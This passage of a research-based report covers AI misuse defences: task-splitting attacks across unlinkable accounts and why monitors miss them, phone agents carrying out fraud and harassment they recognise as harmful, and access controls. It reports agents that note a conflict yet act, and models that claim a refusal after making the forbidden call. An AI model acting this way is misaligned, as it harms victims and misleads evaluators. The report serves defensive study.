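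| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Looking across accounts clearly helped, but Brown and colleagues say the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows and that their monitor does not solve the problem. A real service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

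A task also counted as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its harmful requests, even a late one. Raising an alarm in time is hard even when a monitor can see everything. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on transcripts that each contained a whole task. The better ones were very good at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones. With divided tasks, however, all of them did poorly at raising the first alarm after the agent's first harmful step but before the task was complete, while the harm could still be prevented.

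*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses no account data. The developers trained it to group requests that serve the same hidden purpose, even when their topics look unrelated. In their own test, it detected more than 76% of malicious purposes and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. Two of the developers later helped show why such results may not hold up.

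### Two worlds with identical requests

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what any such system can do. In the job fraud, for example, one account could ask for a cover letter, another for practice interview answers and a third for a short professional biography, and the provider couldn't connect the three accounts.

Suppose a provider receives three requests from three accounts. The accounts could belong to three honest job seekers who don't know each other, or to one person who will combine the answers to get hired under a false name. The provider receives the same words from the same accounts in the same order either way, so any rule it applies will lead to the same decisions. If it answers all three requests, the fraud can go ahead, but if it blocks one, it may turn away an honest job seeker.

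A more intelligent monitor would not help, because any score, summary or prediction that the provider calculates from the requests will be the same in both worlds. A monitor could correctly identify everything each answer is useful for and still not reveal who will combine the answers.

The proof holds even if the provider uses every link it can see, including account details, timing and network data. Its only assumption is that the person has left no link between the three accounts. The provider therefore needs evidence from outside the requests, such as a verified identity.

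### What accurate linkage makes possible

Linkage is a provider's ability to tell that several requests or accounts belong to the same person or group. To measure how much linkage matters, Sun and colleagues gave a hypothetical provider perfect knowledge of what each request contributes to a prohibited task. The provider records the parts it has supplied and blocks any request that would complete a task. The table shows the results when each attacker makes one attempt and sends every request from a new identity.

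| How the ledger groups requests | Prohibited tasks completed | Harmless requests for the same parts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| By the identities the provider can see | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone in one ledger | 0% | 22.3% |
| By who actually combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

If the provider keeps a separate ledger for each visible identity, no ledger accumulates enough requests to trigger a refusal, and every attack succeeds. Keeping a single ledger for all users makes the provider combine strangers' requests into tasks that nobody is attempting, so it blocks more than a fifth of the harmless requests. The provider can avoid both errors by accurately linking requests to the person who made them, because it then needs to refuse only the request that would complete one person's task.

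Without linkage, the provider has to trade one error for the other, and Sun and colleagues worked out the best terms it can get. A task fails if any necessary part is missing, so the provider should block the part that the fewest honest people request. Say that 20 honest people want that part and nothing distinguishes them from the attacker. Stopping the attack for certain means blocking all 20. If the provider flips a coin and blocks either everyone or no one, it blocks 10 honest people on average and the attack succeeds half the time. For a set of tasks, the general rule is:

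lowest possible success rate = 1 − B ÷ D

B is the average number of harmless requests the provider blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every harmful task. In the study's data, D was 1,998 of the 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts, or 17.5%. If the provider could block only 1% of those requests, B would be about 114, and attacks would still succeed at least 94% of the time.

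Recognising regular customers can let a provider stop attacks while blocking far fewer harmless requests. If honest requests for a part keep coming from the same established users while the attacker uses a new identity, the provider can serve the established users and block the new one. In the most favourable case, the provider stopped every attack while blocking about 0.8% of harmless requests, compared with 17.5% when every honest user also looked new.

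Repeated attempts erode that advantage. Suppose a person needs three parts to complete a task, and each request has a 50% chance of getting through. With one attempt at each part, the person gets all three 12.5% of the time (0.5³). With up to five independent attempts at each, the chance is (1 − 0.5⁵)³, or about 91%. In the favourable case above, Sun and colleagues calculated that the success rate would rise from zero to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

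Attackers also learn from each block what doesn't work, while the provider can't tell whether it blocked an attacker or an honest user. In the researchers' simulations, an attacker that adapted to the provider's decisions succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach.

### The test on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues also tested actual defences on 91 artificial programming tasks, which they ran only in an isolated environment. Commercial models refused each task as a whole, and a weaker local model could not complete it alone. The researchers collected 11,393 harmless requests for the tasks' 365 parts and a separate set of 1.5 million ordinary requests. A defence could block at most 1% of the first set and 0.5% of the second.

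None of the ten policies they tested reliably stopped attacks within those limits. Eight were defences that a company could deploy, and the other two were no defence at all and a version of the ledger with perfect knowledge of each request. In the main test, the best deployable defence that stayed within both limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed. TwinGate and an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor blocked nothing or almost nothing at the settings that met the limits. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all of them by the second.

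These results look much worse than those of the earlier studies mainly because the harmless traffic was different. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among ordinary coding and web tasks, where a cluster of similar suspicious requests was a clue. Sun and colleagues deliberately made the attacker indistinguishable by adding many harmless requests for exactly the same parts, then rotating which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker.

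The experiment therefore shows what happens when attackers leave no useful trace. Real attackers may be less careful. Six testers spent two months trying to defeat Brown and colleagues' monitor, using 1,159 user IDs, and they often reused versions of the same attack under different IDs, which helped the monitor catch them.

The 99% figure also depends on how many honest people request the same parts. It comes from a setting with more than 11 matching harmless requests for every attack request. With only one harmless match per attack request, the best defence within the limits held the attack success rate to about 40% on the first attempt, although 84% of attacks succeeded within five attempts. A provider may therefore have a better chance of protecting an obscure capability than one that thousands of programmers use every day. Sun and colleagues could not say which situation is more common,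 because public data don't show who combines answers.

### Are the limits on false blocks too strict?

Limits of 1% and 0.5% sound demanding, but when misuse is rare, most blocks would still be mistakes, as with the classifiers for weapons requests. Imagine a provider that receives 10 million harmless requests a day, of which 100,000 ask for something that could also form part of a prohibited task. The provider also receives 80 requests from 20 people who have each divided such a task into four. (All of these numbers are invented.)

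At the limits, the provider would block 50,500 harmless requests a day, made up of 1,000 of the 100,000 and 49,500 of the other 9.9 million. Even if it also blocked all 80 harmful ones, 99.8% of its blocks would be mistakes. Staff reviewing the blocks would go through about 630 false alarms for each harmful request.

Blocking more requests would stop more attacks but turn away more honest users. When every honest user looked new, the ideal provider had to block 17.5% of the requests for potentially useful parts. At that rate, a service would turn away about 17,500 honest users a day instead of 1,000.

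### How often do people spread misuse over accounts?

The experiments can't show how often attackers divide harmful tasks in practice, because the researchers chose how many attacks to include and how to divide them. Providers' threat reports describe real cases, several of which involve large numbers of accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a network of more than 20 dating apps that used Claude to play some 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. The apps told users that everyone on them was human. Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and according to Anthropic, the deception and how the apps made money were "not visible from inside any exchange". The operator obtained access through resellers and rotated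 its accounts, as happened in "many of the cases" in the report.

The largest numbers come from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba collected Claude's answers through a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and quickly switched to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. It also says Moonshot, another Chinese developer, sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, so few accounts may have stood out by volume. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, but the figures show that a well-funded organisation can obtain thousands of identities.

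Linking requests by account can also mislead a provider, because one account may serve many people. One account that Anthropic investigated was a reseller's relay, which served more than a dozen unrelated customers. If a provider treated such an account as one person, it could combine the customers' requests into a task that none of them was attempting.

Some operations also use several companies' models, so no single provider has all the requests. The dating apps used Claude for conversation and other developers' models for images and suggested replies. Another operator served researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and built a feature that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned that operator's accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat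 activity is "seldom limited to one platform" and sometimes involves more than one AI model.

None of these reports gives the share of misuse that people spread across multiple accounts. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse", since it chose the most notable and novel ones. Its analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse counts each account separately, so it doesn't show how many belonged to the same people. Many operators in the reports also seem to have wanted extra accounts to get around bans and regional restrictions, not necessarily to hide a task by dividing it.

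The reports could also understate the problem. A provider can describe a network of accounts only after it has connected them, so people who kept their accounts unlinkable would look like unrelated users, if the provider noticed them at all. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning each one separately. It can also require identity checks, though these have drawbacks.

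## Why do models that recognise a harmful request still carry it out as agents?

Decomposition works because it hides a harmful purpose, but agents also often carry out harmful goals that users state plainly, even though the model would have called the same goal harmful if asked. Researchers have found this gap between recognising harm and refusing in many models, though its size varies enormously, and some models of late 2026 refuse most openly malicious tasks.

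### What changes when a model gets tools

A phone agent works in a loop. Software sends the model a screenshot, the user's goal and a list of recent actions. The model returns one action, such as tapping a certain point or typing some text. The software performs it and sends a new screenshot, until the model marks the task as finished. To refuse, the model has to end the task early and give a reason, and by then it may have done part of the harm.

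A provider's response classifier is much less useful when the model acts as an agent. The classifier can check the text of an abusive message that a chatbot writes, but an agent reporting somebody's post may output a pair of screen coordinates, which can't be interpreted without the screenshot and the user's goal. A provider can also withhold a chatbot's text before anyone sees it, but once an agent has tapped "send", the message is on another company's servers.

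Agents that use ordinary apps are also hard for the app companies to control. They work through the same screens as people, so they don't need API access. They send touches to an app instead of commands to a browser, so they produce none of the usual signals of automated browsing.

The first warnings came in 2024. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) recount in *Mind the GAP* that a browser agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people reworded the prompts, although the model refused the same requests in chat. AgentHarm, a benchmark from the same period, found leading models "surprisingly compliant" with malicious agent tasks. These tests mostly used simulated tools, so they did not show whether an agent could finish such tasks in real apps.

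### Misuse on real phones

In June 2026 a team at Fudan University, separate from the Sun and colleagues who studied decomposition, tested this on commercial apps. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, collected 144 cases of misuse from official sources and adapted them to 27 Chinese apps. They used plain instructions with no jailbreaks, and ran three tests:

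- In the single-step test, the model saw the phone's home screen and one of 1,381 instructions. The researchers recorded whether it refused straight away.
- In the recorded test, the model worked through screenshots of a person doing each of 144 tasks and had to choose the same action as the person at every step. One mismatch ended the attempt.
- In the real-phone test, five agents attempted 50 tasks from start to finish. A person approved each action and blocked the final harmful one, so a completed task is one in which the agent tried to take that last step.

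The table also shows how often six of the models called a misuse task harmful when asked to judge it. A dash means the study gives no figure.

| Model | Called harmful when asked | Refused at first step | Completed, recorded tasks | Refused, real phone | Completed, real phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 37.9% | 6.3% | 76% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 21.9% | 34.0% | – | – |
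| Seed 2.0 Pro | 82.6% | 7.5% | 27.1% | 20% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 4.4% | 39.6% | 14% | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 93.1% | 2.2% | 53.5% | – | – |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 60.4% | 0% | 29.9% | 0% | 96% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 68.8% | 0% | 48.6% | 0% | 78% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 64.6% | 0% | 33.3% | – | – |

The last three are small models built to operate screens, and anyone can download and run them. On real phones, the five agents completed an average of 68.8% of the tasks, but GPT-5.4 completed 6% and the other four each completed at least 78%.

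The recorded test makes agents look less capable than they are, because it fails any agent that takes a different route from the person's. AutoGLM-Phone completed 30% of the recorded tasks and 96% of those on real phones. (The 50 real-phone tasks were a random selection from the 144.)

Some of the low refusal rates reflect disagreement over what the rules should be. Sun and colleagues counted a task as misuse if completing it would break one of six laws and regulations. About 12% of the original 144 cases fall under "social polarisation", which includes promoting anti-marriage views and flaunting wealth, and plenty of people would not want a model to refuse those. This disagreement can't be the main explanation, though, because refusals were rarest for some things that nearly everyone prohibits. At the first step, Gemini refused 7.2% of the harassment tasks but only 1.4% of the fraud tasks,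 and Seed refused 11.5% and 2.8%.

Almost every agent in the recorded test also completed fraud tasks more often than tasks in any other category. Much of this fraud consists of sending messages and posting contact details, which agents do well. Like phishing emails, these messages and posts look ordinary on their own.

### Recognising harm and refusing to cause it

To test whether a model recognises harmful tasks that it carries out, Sun and colleagues kept the agent's standing instructions and the screenshot the same, but changed the user's message to ask whether the task was harmful and why, instead of instructing the agent to do it. GUI-Owl called 68.8% of the 144 misuse tasks harmful, and its reasons mostly agreed with the researchers' own. It also correctly identified all 144 tasks in a harmless comparison set as harmless. Yet it refused none of the misuse tasks when it received them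 as instructions.

GUI-Owl failed about half of the recorded tasks and 11 of the 50 tasks on real phones, but only because it lacked the skill to complete them.

For GPT-5.4, the gap between recognising harm and refusing is smaller than its first actions suggest. It called 96.5% of the tasks harmful but refused only 37.9% at the first step, a gap of almost 59 points. On real phones, where it could also refuse at later steps, it refused 76%. Testing only the first action therefore understates how often a model eventually refuses.

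"Recognise" may also be too strong a word. A model that can label a task as harmful when asked doesn't necessarily check for harm while carrying the task out. The failure could be that the model doesn't make this check, or that it detects the harm and goes ahead anyway.

Sun and colleagues' evidence points to the first. In two of the small models, they identified "safety neurons", parts of the network that respond more strongly to harmful questions than to harmless ones. These neurons were much less active when the model was told to carry out a misuse task than when it was asked to judge the same task. But the judging prompt contains the word "harmful", which could itself have made the neurons more active. The comparison did not include judgements of harmless tasks, which would have shown how large that effect was.

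Other experiments point to the second. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the AgentHarm requests in several forms. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94.1% of them in ordinary chat, and 96.3% when its instructions described it as an agent but gave it no tools. It refused 39.5% when it could see the tools but was told to answer in words, and 9.6% when it was told to use them. Every model refused less with tools than in chat, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The researchers could still tell from each model's internal activity whether a request was harmful, but the models seemed to need a much stronger sign of harm before refusing.

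*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found models that identified a problem in their reasoning and acted anyway. In 81–87% of the runs in which one DeepSeek model did harm, it had written down the conflict before confirming the action. The study's tasks came from well-meaning users and became dangerous only when the agent combined facts from different screens, so they don't measure misuse. A warning stopped agents far more often when it was in the user's instruction than when they read it on a screen.

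Both failures probably occur, perhaps even in the same model. A reminder to think about safety should help with the first but much less with the second.

### Does a refusal in chat carry over?

Comparing overall refusal rates can mislead, because a model may refuse different requests in chat than it does with tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, therefore looked only at harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, and checked how it handled a matching request when it had tools. The five open-weight models tested made an unsafe tool call in 10% to 52% of these cases.

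Command R 7B, the model at 10%, called a tool for only 11% of all harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also tended not to use tools for harmless requests, so it was not being especially careful about harmful ones. A model can look safe because it does little, and that apparent safety may disappear once its developer makes it a better agent.

Cartagena and Teixeira found that six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, sometimes refused a request in their final message after making the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the models' instructions told them to check that each action was authorised. An evaluator who read only the final message would have counted these as successful refusals.

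### Harm that no single action reveals

Sun and colleagues describe two kinds of misuse that an agent could commit without taking any action that looks wrong.

Some acts are harmful only when repeated. Reporting everything a rival has posted is an attack, even though reporting a single post that breaks a platform's rules helps the platform. The same is true of fake likes and reviews. Facebook's reviewers had a similar problem with the Stop the Steal groups.

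In the study, the instruction often revealed the plan, so a model could have refused at the start. A real user, who controls the software that runs the loop, can hide the plan by asking for one report, restarting the agent and asking again. Each request then looks to the model like an unrelated, ordinary task, and the provider again has to link the requests. The experiment doesn't show how well agents carry out such plans at scale, because a repeated task counted as complete after two actions.

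Agents are still fairly bad at some of these tasks. On recorded tasks involving unfair competition, such as fake reviews and mass reporting, Seed completed 8.3% and AutoGLM-Phone 13.9%. Sun and colleagues attribute these low rates to complicated menus, which will give less protection as agents improve.

Other acts are harmful only in context. The study's example is a comment that no face has been detected, which would be harmless under a video of an empty room but is presumably a jibe about looks under a person's livestream. A filter that checks only the instruction can't distinguish the two cases, but the model also receives the screen as input and, in principle, can. The model is therefore better placed than the filter to refuse this kind of misuse.

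### Which defences worked?

Sun and colleagues tested four defences, three of which rely on the model's own ability to recognise harm.

A safety reminder in the standing instructions helped least. It raised refusals from 8.3% to 27.8% for Seed and from 2.8% to 14.6% for Qwen, but had no effect on refusals by the three small models. Gupta and colleagues' reminder worked better on some older models. It cut the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe tool calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

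Making the model review its own output before acting worked much better. Seed's refusal rate rose to 95.1% and Qwen's to 88.2%, but tasks took about 2.7 times as long. Among the small models, GUI-Owl's rate rose from zero to 47.9%, but AutoGLM-Phone's rose only to 4.9%.

The third defence strengthens the safety neurons directly as the model chooses its first action. At one setting, GUI-Owl refused 62.5% of misuse tasks and completed 6.9%, down from 48.6%, while its success on ordinary tasks fell only from 61.2% to 59.7%. Gupta and colleagues got worse results with a related method on their five models. It nearly eliminated unsafe calls only when it also suppressed harmless tool use or garbled the output.

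The last defence is a separate model that reads the instruction before the agent starts. A very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, caught all 144 misuse tasks but also flagged 11.1% of the harmless ones. If misuse is rare, most of the tasks it flagged would be harmless, as with the classifiers for weapons requests.

Sun and colleagues conclude that covert misuse, such as coordinated fake reviews, remains largely unsolved, even though a detector missed no misuse in the 144 tasks, which included this kind. The detector probably succeeded because the test instructions contained enough evidence of misuse. A request to an agent for one favourable restaurant review contains almost no such evidence.

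None of these defences helps against someone who downloads a model and runs it at home, because that person can leave them out. The small models that never refused are also cheap to run. GUI-Owl, for example, runs on a single consumer graphics card and took 58 seconds per task on average, compared with 78 for a person.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Developers have known about the problem for some time. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" when operating a computer through its screen, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

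By September, the figures were much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives refusal rates on 112 malicious computer-use tasks covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7%, Sonnet 5 84.7% and Opus 5 93.8%. As coding agents, the models refused 83.6% to 90.7% of malicious requests and still helped with at least 96.9% of legitimate ones. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.

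Training may not explain the whole difference between 85.7% and the 21.9% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored in the phone study, because Anthropic wrote its own tasks, based on its own policy, and they may be more openly malicious. New models also don't always improve on earlier ones. Mythos 5.1 refused fewer computer-use tasks than Opus 5, which did worst of the four Claude models tested as coding agents. More refusals can also make a model less useful. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 turned down malicious cyber requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also turned down more legitimate ones.

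OpenAI now evaluates what its agents do as well as what they say. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising harmful agent requests and avoiding harmful actions. On cybersecurity, Astra behaved safely in 97.0% of difficult chat cases and in 99.2% and 99.7% of cases in two sets of agent tests. The chat and agent prompts were not matched, so this doesn't prove that Astra's refusals carry over from chat, but the results show no sign of the large drop that Rodríguez and colleagues measured in Llama.

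Training therefore seems able to close much of the gap when the harm is clear from the instruction and the provider controls the model. It can do much less when the request is for a single ordinary-looking review or report, because the model may have no evidence of harm.

Permissions don't depend on the model's judgement. When Cartagena and Teixeira added software that blocked forbidden tool calls, the models attempted them just as often but leaked less private information. In their tests, the organisation running the agent set the rules. On a private phone, however, the person who grants permissions or confirms actions is often the one who wants the harm done, so permissions can prevent misuse only if somebody else controls them, such as the model's provider or the company that runs the app.

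## Which changes to APIs, agents and products would enforce a policy, and at what cost?

An agent's permissions do little to stop a user who can change them, so providers have to rely mainly on measures they control themselves. They decide who can open an account, what approved customers can do with a model, and which features to offer. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI tightened these controls considerably, above all for cybersecurity. Their documents describe the controls in detail but contain almost no evidence of how much misuse the controls prevent.

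### Identity verification

A ban achieves little if the user can open another account in minutes. Anthropic found one proxy service (a business that resells access to Claude through its own accounts) running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that "when one account is banned, a new one takes its place".

Identity checks make each new account harder to get. They also give the provider some of the information it needs to link accounts. Sun and colleagues proved that, without such links, a provider can't reliably stop a task divided among accounts.

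According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may have to show a physical government photo ID and take a live selfie. Organisations must also supply their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic asks for this when people try to use certain capabilities or as part of routine integrity checks. OpenAI makes organisations verify their identity before using its latest models. Forrester expected this to tie each developer to a single organisation (*OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*).

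Neither company seems to have published figures on how many banned users these checks keep out. The checks also establish only who opened an account, and the owner can lend it or sell access to it, or someone can steal it. To prevent theft, OpenAI requires individuals in its cybersecurity programme to have a physical security key, which holds a credential that nobody can copy. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that those without one keep ordinary access to ChatGPT.

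### Restricted access for vetted users

A penetration tester, hired by a company to break into its systems, may ask Claude for the same attack code a criminal would. Claude would help criminals if it answered every such request, but refusing them all would leave systems untested. A provider can treat testers and criminals differently if it knows who the customer is and what work the customer does.

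Anthropic now offers one model in two forms on this basis. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but only vetted security teams and life scientists can use it.

For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
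|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

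Applicants for the two higher levels must attest that they run background checks and control their outgoing network traffic, among other precautions. No level permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data.

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares them on requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits into one attack. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI turns off its separate filters, yet the same model completed only 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

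Turning off the filters made little difference in this test because the model itself refused almost everything. Blue may help much more with everyday defensive work, which the test did not cover. The results show that a provider can serve specialists without serving everyone, but they can't be used to determine how many criminals pass the vetting or get the same help elsewhere.

Unauthorized users have already gained access to a restricted model at least once. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave more than 40 companies and institutions access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Members of a Discord group told Bloomberg they got in the same day, according to Tech Brew (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and Fortune (2026) reports that the group used this person's access, along with leaked information about Anthropic's practices, to guess where the model was. The group had reportedly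 not used the model for cyberattacks. Stricter customer vetting would not have kept the group out, because it came in through a supplier.

Some current rules limit the damage from such leaks. Anthropic requires approved organisations to replace their API keys (the passwords software uses) at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. OpenAI accepts requests for its newer restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, only from network addresses on an approved list.

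The best-documented benefit of restricted access is that approved users found security flaws. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reported that partners using Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious ones. That is a good reason to give defenders access, but it isn't evidence that denying access to others reduced attacks.

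### Rules for resellers and application builders

Vetting a customer achieves little if the customer then passes the model on to strangers. By default, Anthropic's cyber approval therefore covers only an organisation's internal security work and independent research such as bug hunting. A company that wants to serve clients needs separate approval for each product, and Anthropic distinguishes three kinds:

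- In a managed service, the company's own staff operate Claude, and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed.
- In a constrained product, clients use software built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output.
- In an unconstrained product, clients can, for example, write their own prompts. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for these.

OpenAI likewise tells customers not to enable Daybreak for customer-facing applications or third parties.

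These rules burden small software firms most. A consultancy can have its analysts operate Claude for clients, but a start-up that sells a security chatbot can't offer those capabilities. The rules also depend on the provider noticing violations. Proxy services don't ask for approval, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes them spreading traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, which makes them harder to spot.

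### Limits on fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a customer's own examples. Siddiqui and colleagues note that it can weaken a model's refusals. A customer who can fine-tune may therefore be able to remove the part of the usage policy that the provider trained into the model. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* says the company doesn't allow fine-tuning of GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. In May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and in July it cut off those that had not recently run a fine-tuned model. Remaining customers can train new versions until January 6, 2027.

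OpenAI's closure of self-serve fine-tuning probably shouldn't count as a safety measure. The notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum, gives no reason, and the developer who posted it guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. The closure will still prevent some misuse if anyone was using the service to remove refusals, but OpenAI has given no figures on that. The closure burdens businesses with specialised needs, but Tessl, a software vendor, pointed out that they can still fine-tune open models and, through cloud companies, Gemini and Claude.

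### Permissions and confirmation for agents

Narrow permissions are useful when a model fails to refuse, because an agent without access to a bank account can't empty it. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to list the systems an agent may use and the actions it may take, enforce the list with a permission profile, and run the agent in a sandbox cut off from sensitive systems and the open internet.

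More elaborate versions track where information came from. The software labels each source as trusted or untrusted, then blocks a sensitive action, such as a bank transfer, if untrusted material influenced it. Unlike refusal training, this can guarantee that certain actions never happen. But Siddiqui and colleagues warn that reliable labels are hard to get, and that working out what influenced an action can take more computation than generating the answer.

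Confirmation adds a check just before an action. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, "auto-review" evaluates actions that need elevated permissions and can block those that seem destructive. Because it is software, it avoids the boredom that human reviewers can feel, but it can make mistakes. OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers to use auto-review, partly through the app's defaults, but doesn't require it. In Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, qualified people must approve code changes, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*.

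OpenAI reports no measured effect for any of these precautions. They seem best suited to protecting an organisation from agents' mistakes or employees who exceed their authority. Confirmation takes time, and people who must approve 200 actions a day will probably stop reading them, so it makes sense to reserve human approval for the few that are irreversible.

### Caps on volume

Usage caps address harm that comes from scale, such as mass reporting or thousands of campaign messages. OpenAI limits how many requests and how much text each customer can send, but it justifies these limits on grounds of fairness and reliability, not misuse prevention.

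A cap's effect depends on how hard it is to get another account. Suppose a provider allows 100 campaign messages per account per day, and somebody wants to send 10,000. That would take 100 days with one account, but only one day with 100. The cap is a minor nuisance if accounts are free, but if each one requires a different person's passport, the sender has to recruit 100 people to finish in a day. Moonshot's accounts each sent so few requests that they would have stayed under almost any cap.

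Some evidence supports caps on social media, including the simulations of WhatsApp's forwarding limit, but there seems to be no comparable study of whether caps reduce AI misuse. The burden falls on honest customers with large workloads. OpenAI sets limits by usage tier, so they are probably tighter for newcomers than for established businesses.

### Private defaults, missing features and delays

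A provider can also offer a capability for only some uses. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, business customers could use Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, which looks for vulnerabilities in their code and suggests patches. A scanner gives customers much less freedom than a chat window where they could ask for ransomware. Some risk remains, since a list of flaws in widely used software would also help an attacker.

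Grok's reply bot shows what private defaults and delays might do. If X had shown each edited picture only to the person who asked for it, that person would have had to choose to publish it. Many would have, but the bot would not have placed every picture under the original photograph. A short delay would have given X time to check the finished picture, much as Goldstein and colleagues proposed for posts that seem likely to go viral. Either change would have targeted publication more directly than X's paywall did.

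The managed services that Anthropic permits come closest to a delay of this kind, because staff must review the work before a client sees it. Nobody appears to have measured what delays or private defaults do to the misuse of AI models. These changes would inconvenience everyone who values an immediate public answer, including people who ask Grok to check a fact. X could reduce the inconvenience by delaying only edited pictures of real people.

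### How a safety case combines effort and harm

Most of these measures make misuse slower or more expensive but not impossible, so a provider needs a way to judge whether they are enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that a developer can argue that a weak model lacks the ability to do serious harm, but for a capable model it has to show that its controls work.

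Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. By a novice they mean somebody with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer works in four steps:

1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. Paid testers try to get the requests answered. The developer records how many answers each tester gets and how long it takes.
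3. The developer adds the time that bans would cost. It doesn't actually ban the testers, since that would interrupt the experiment. It tells them when it would have banned them, and a second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.
4. The developer uses the total time to estimate how much harm the model would add.

The third step shows why bans and identity checks work best together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person needs 100 answers and gets banned after every five, for a total of 20 bans. If opening a new account takes ten minutes, the bans add just over three hours, but if getting past an identity check takes two days each time, they add 40 days.

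For the last step, the basic formula is:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average chance of success depends on how long people will keep trying, and safeguards lower it by using up some of that time. If a person has a 5% chance of success after four weeks with an unguarded model, and getting the same answers past the safeguards takes another eight weeks, they need 12 weeks to reach 5%.

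In another invented example, ten people a year make an attempt. Five give up after four weeks and five after 12.

| | Chance after 4 weeks | Chance after 12 weeks | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 1% | 2% | 0.15 |
| Model without safeguards | 5% | 20% | 1.25 |
| Model with safeguards | 1% | 5% | 0.30 |

The unguarded model adds 1.10 successes a year to the 0.15 that would happen anyway, and the guarded model adds 0.15. The developer multiplies each increase by the damage per success to get the added harm, then compares that harm with a limit it set in advance.

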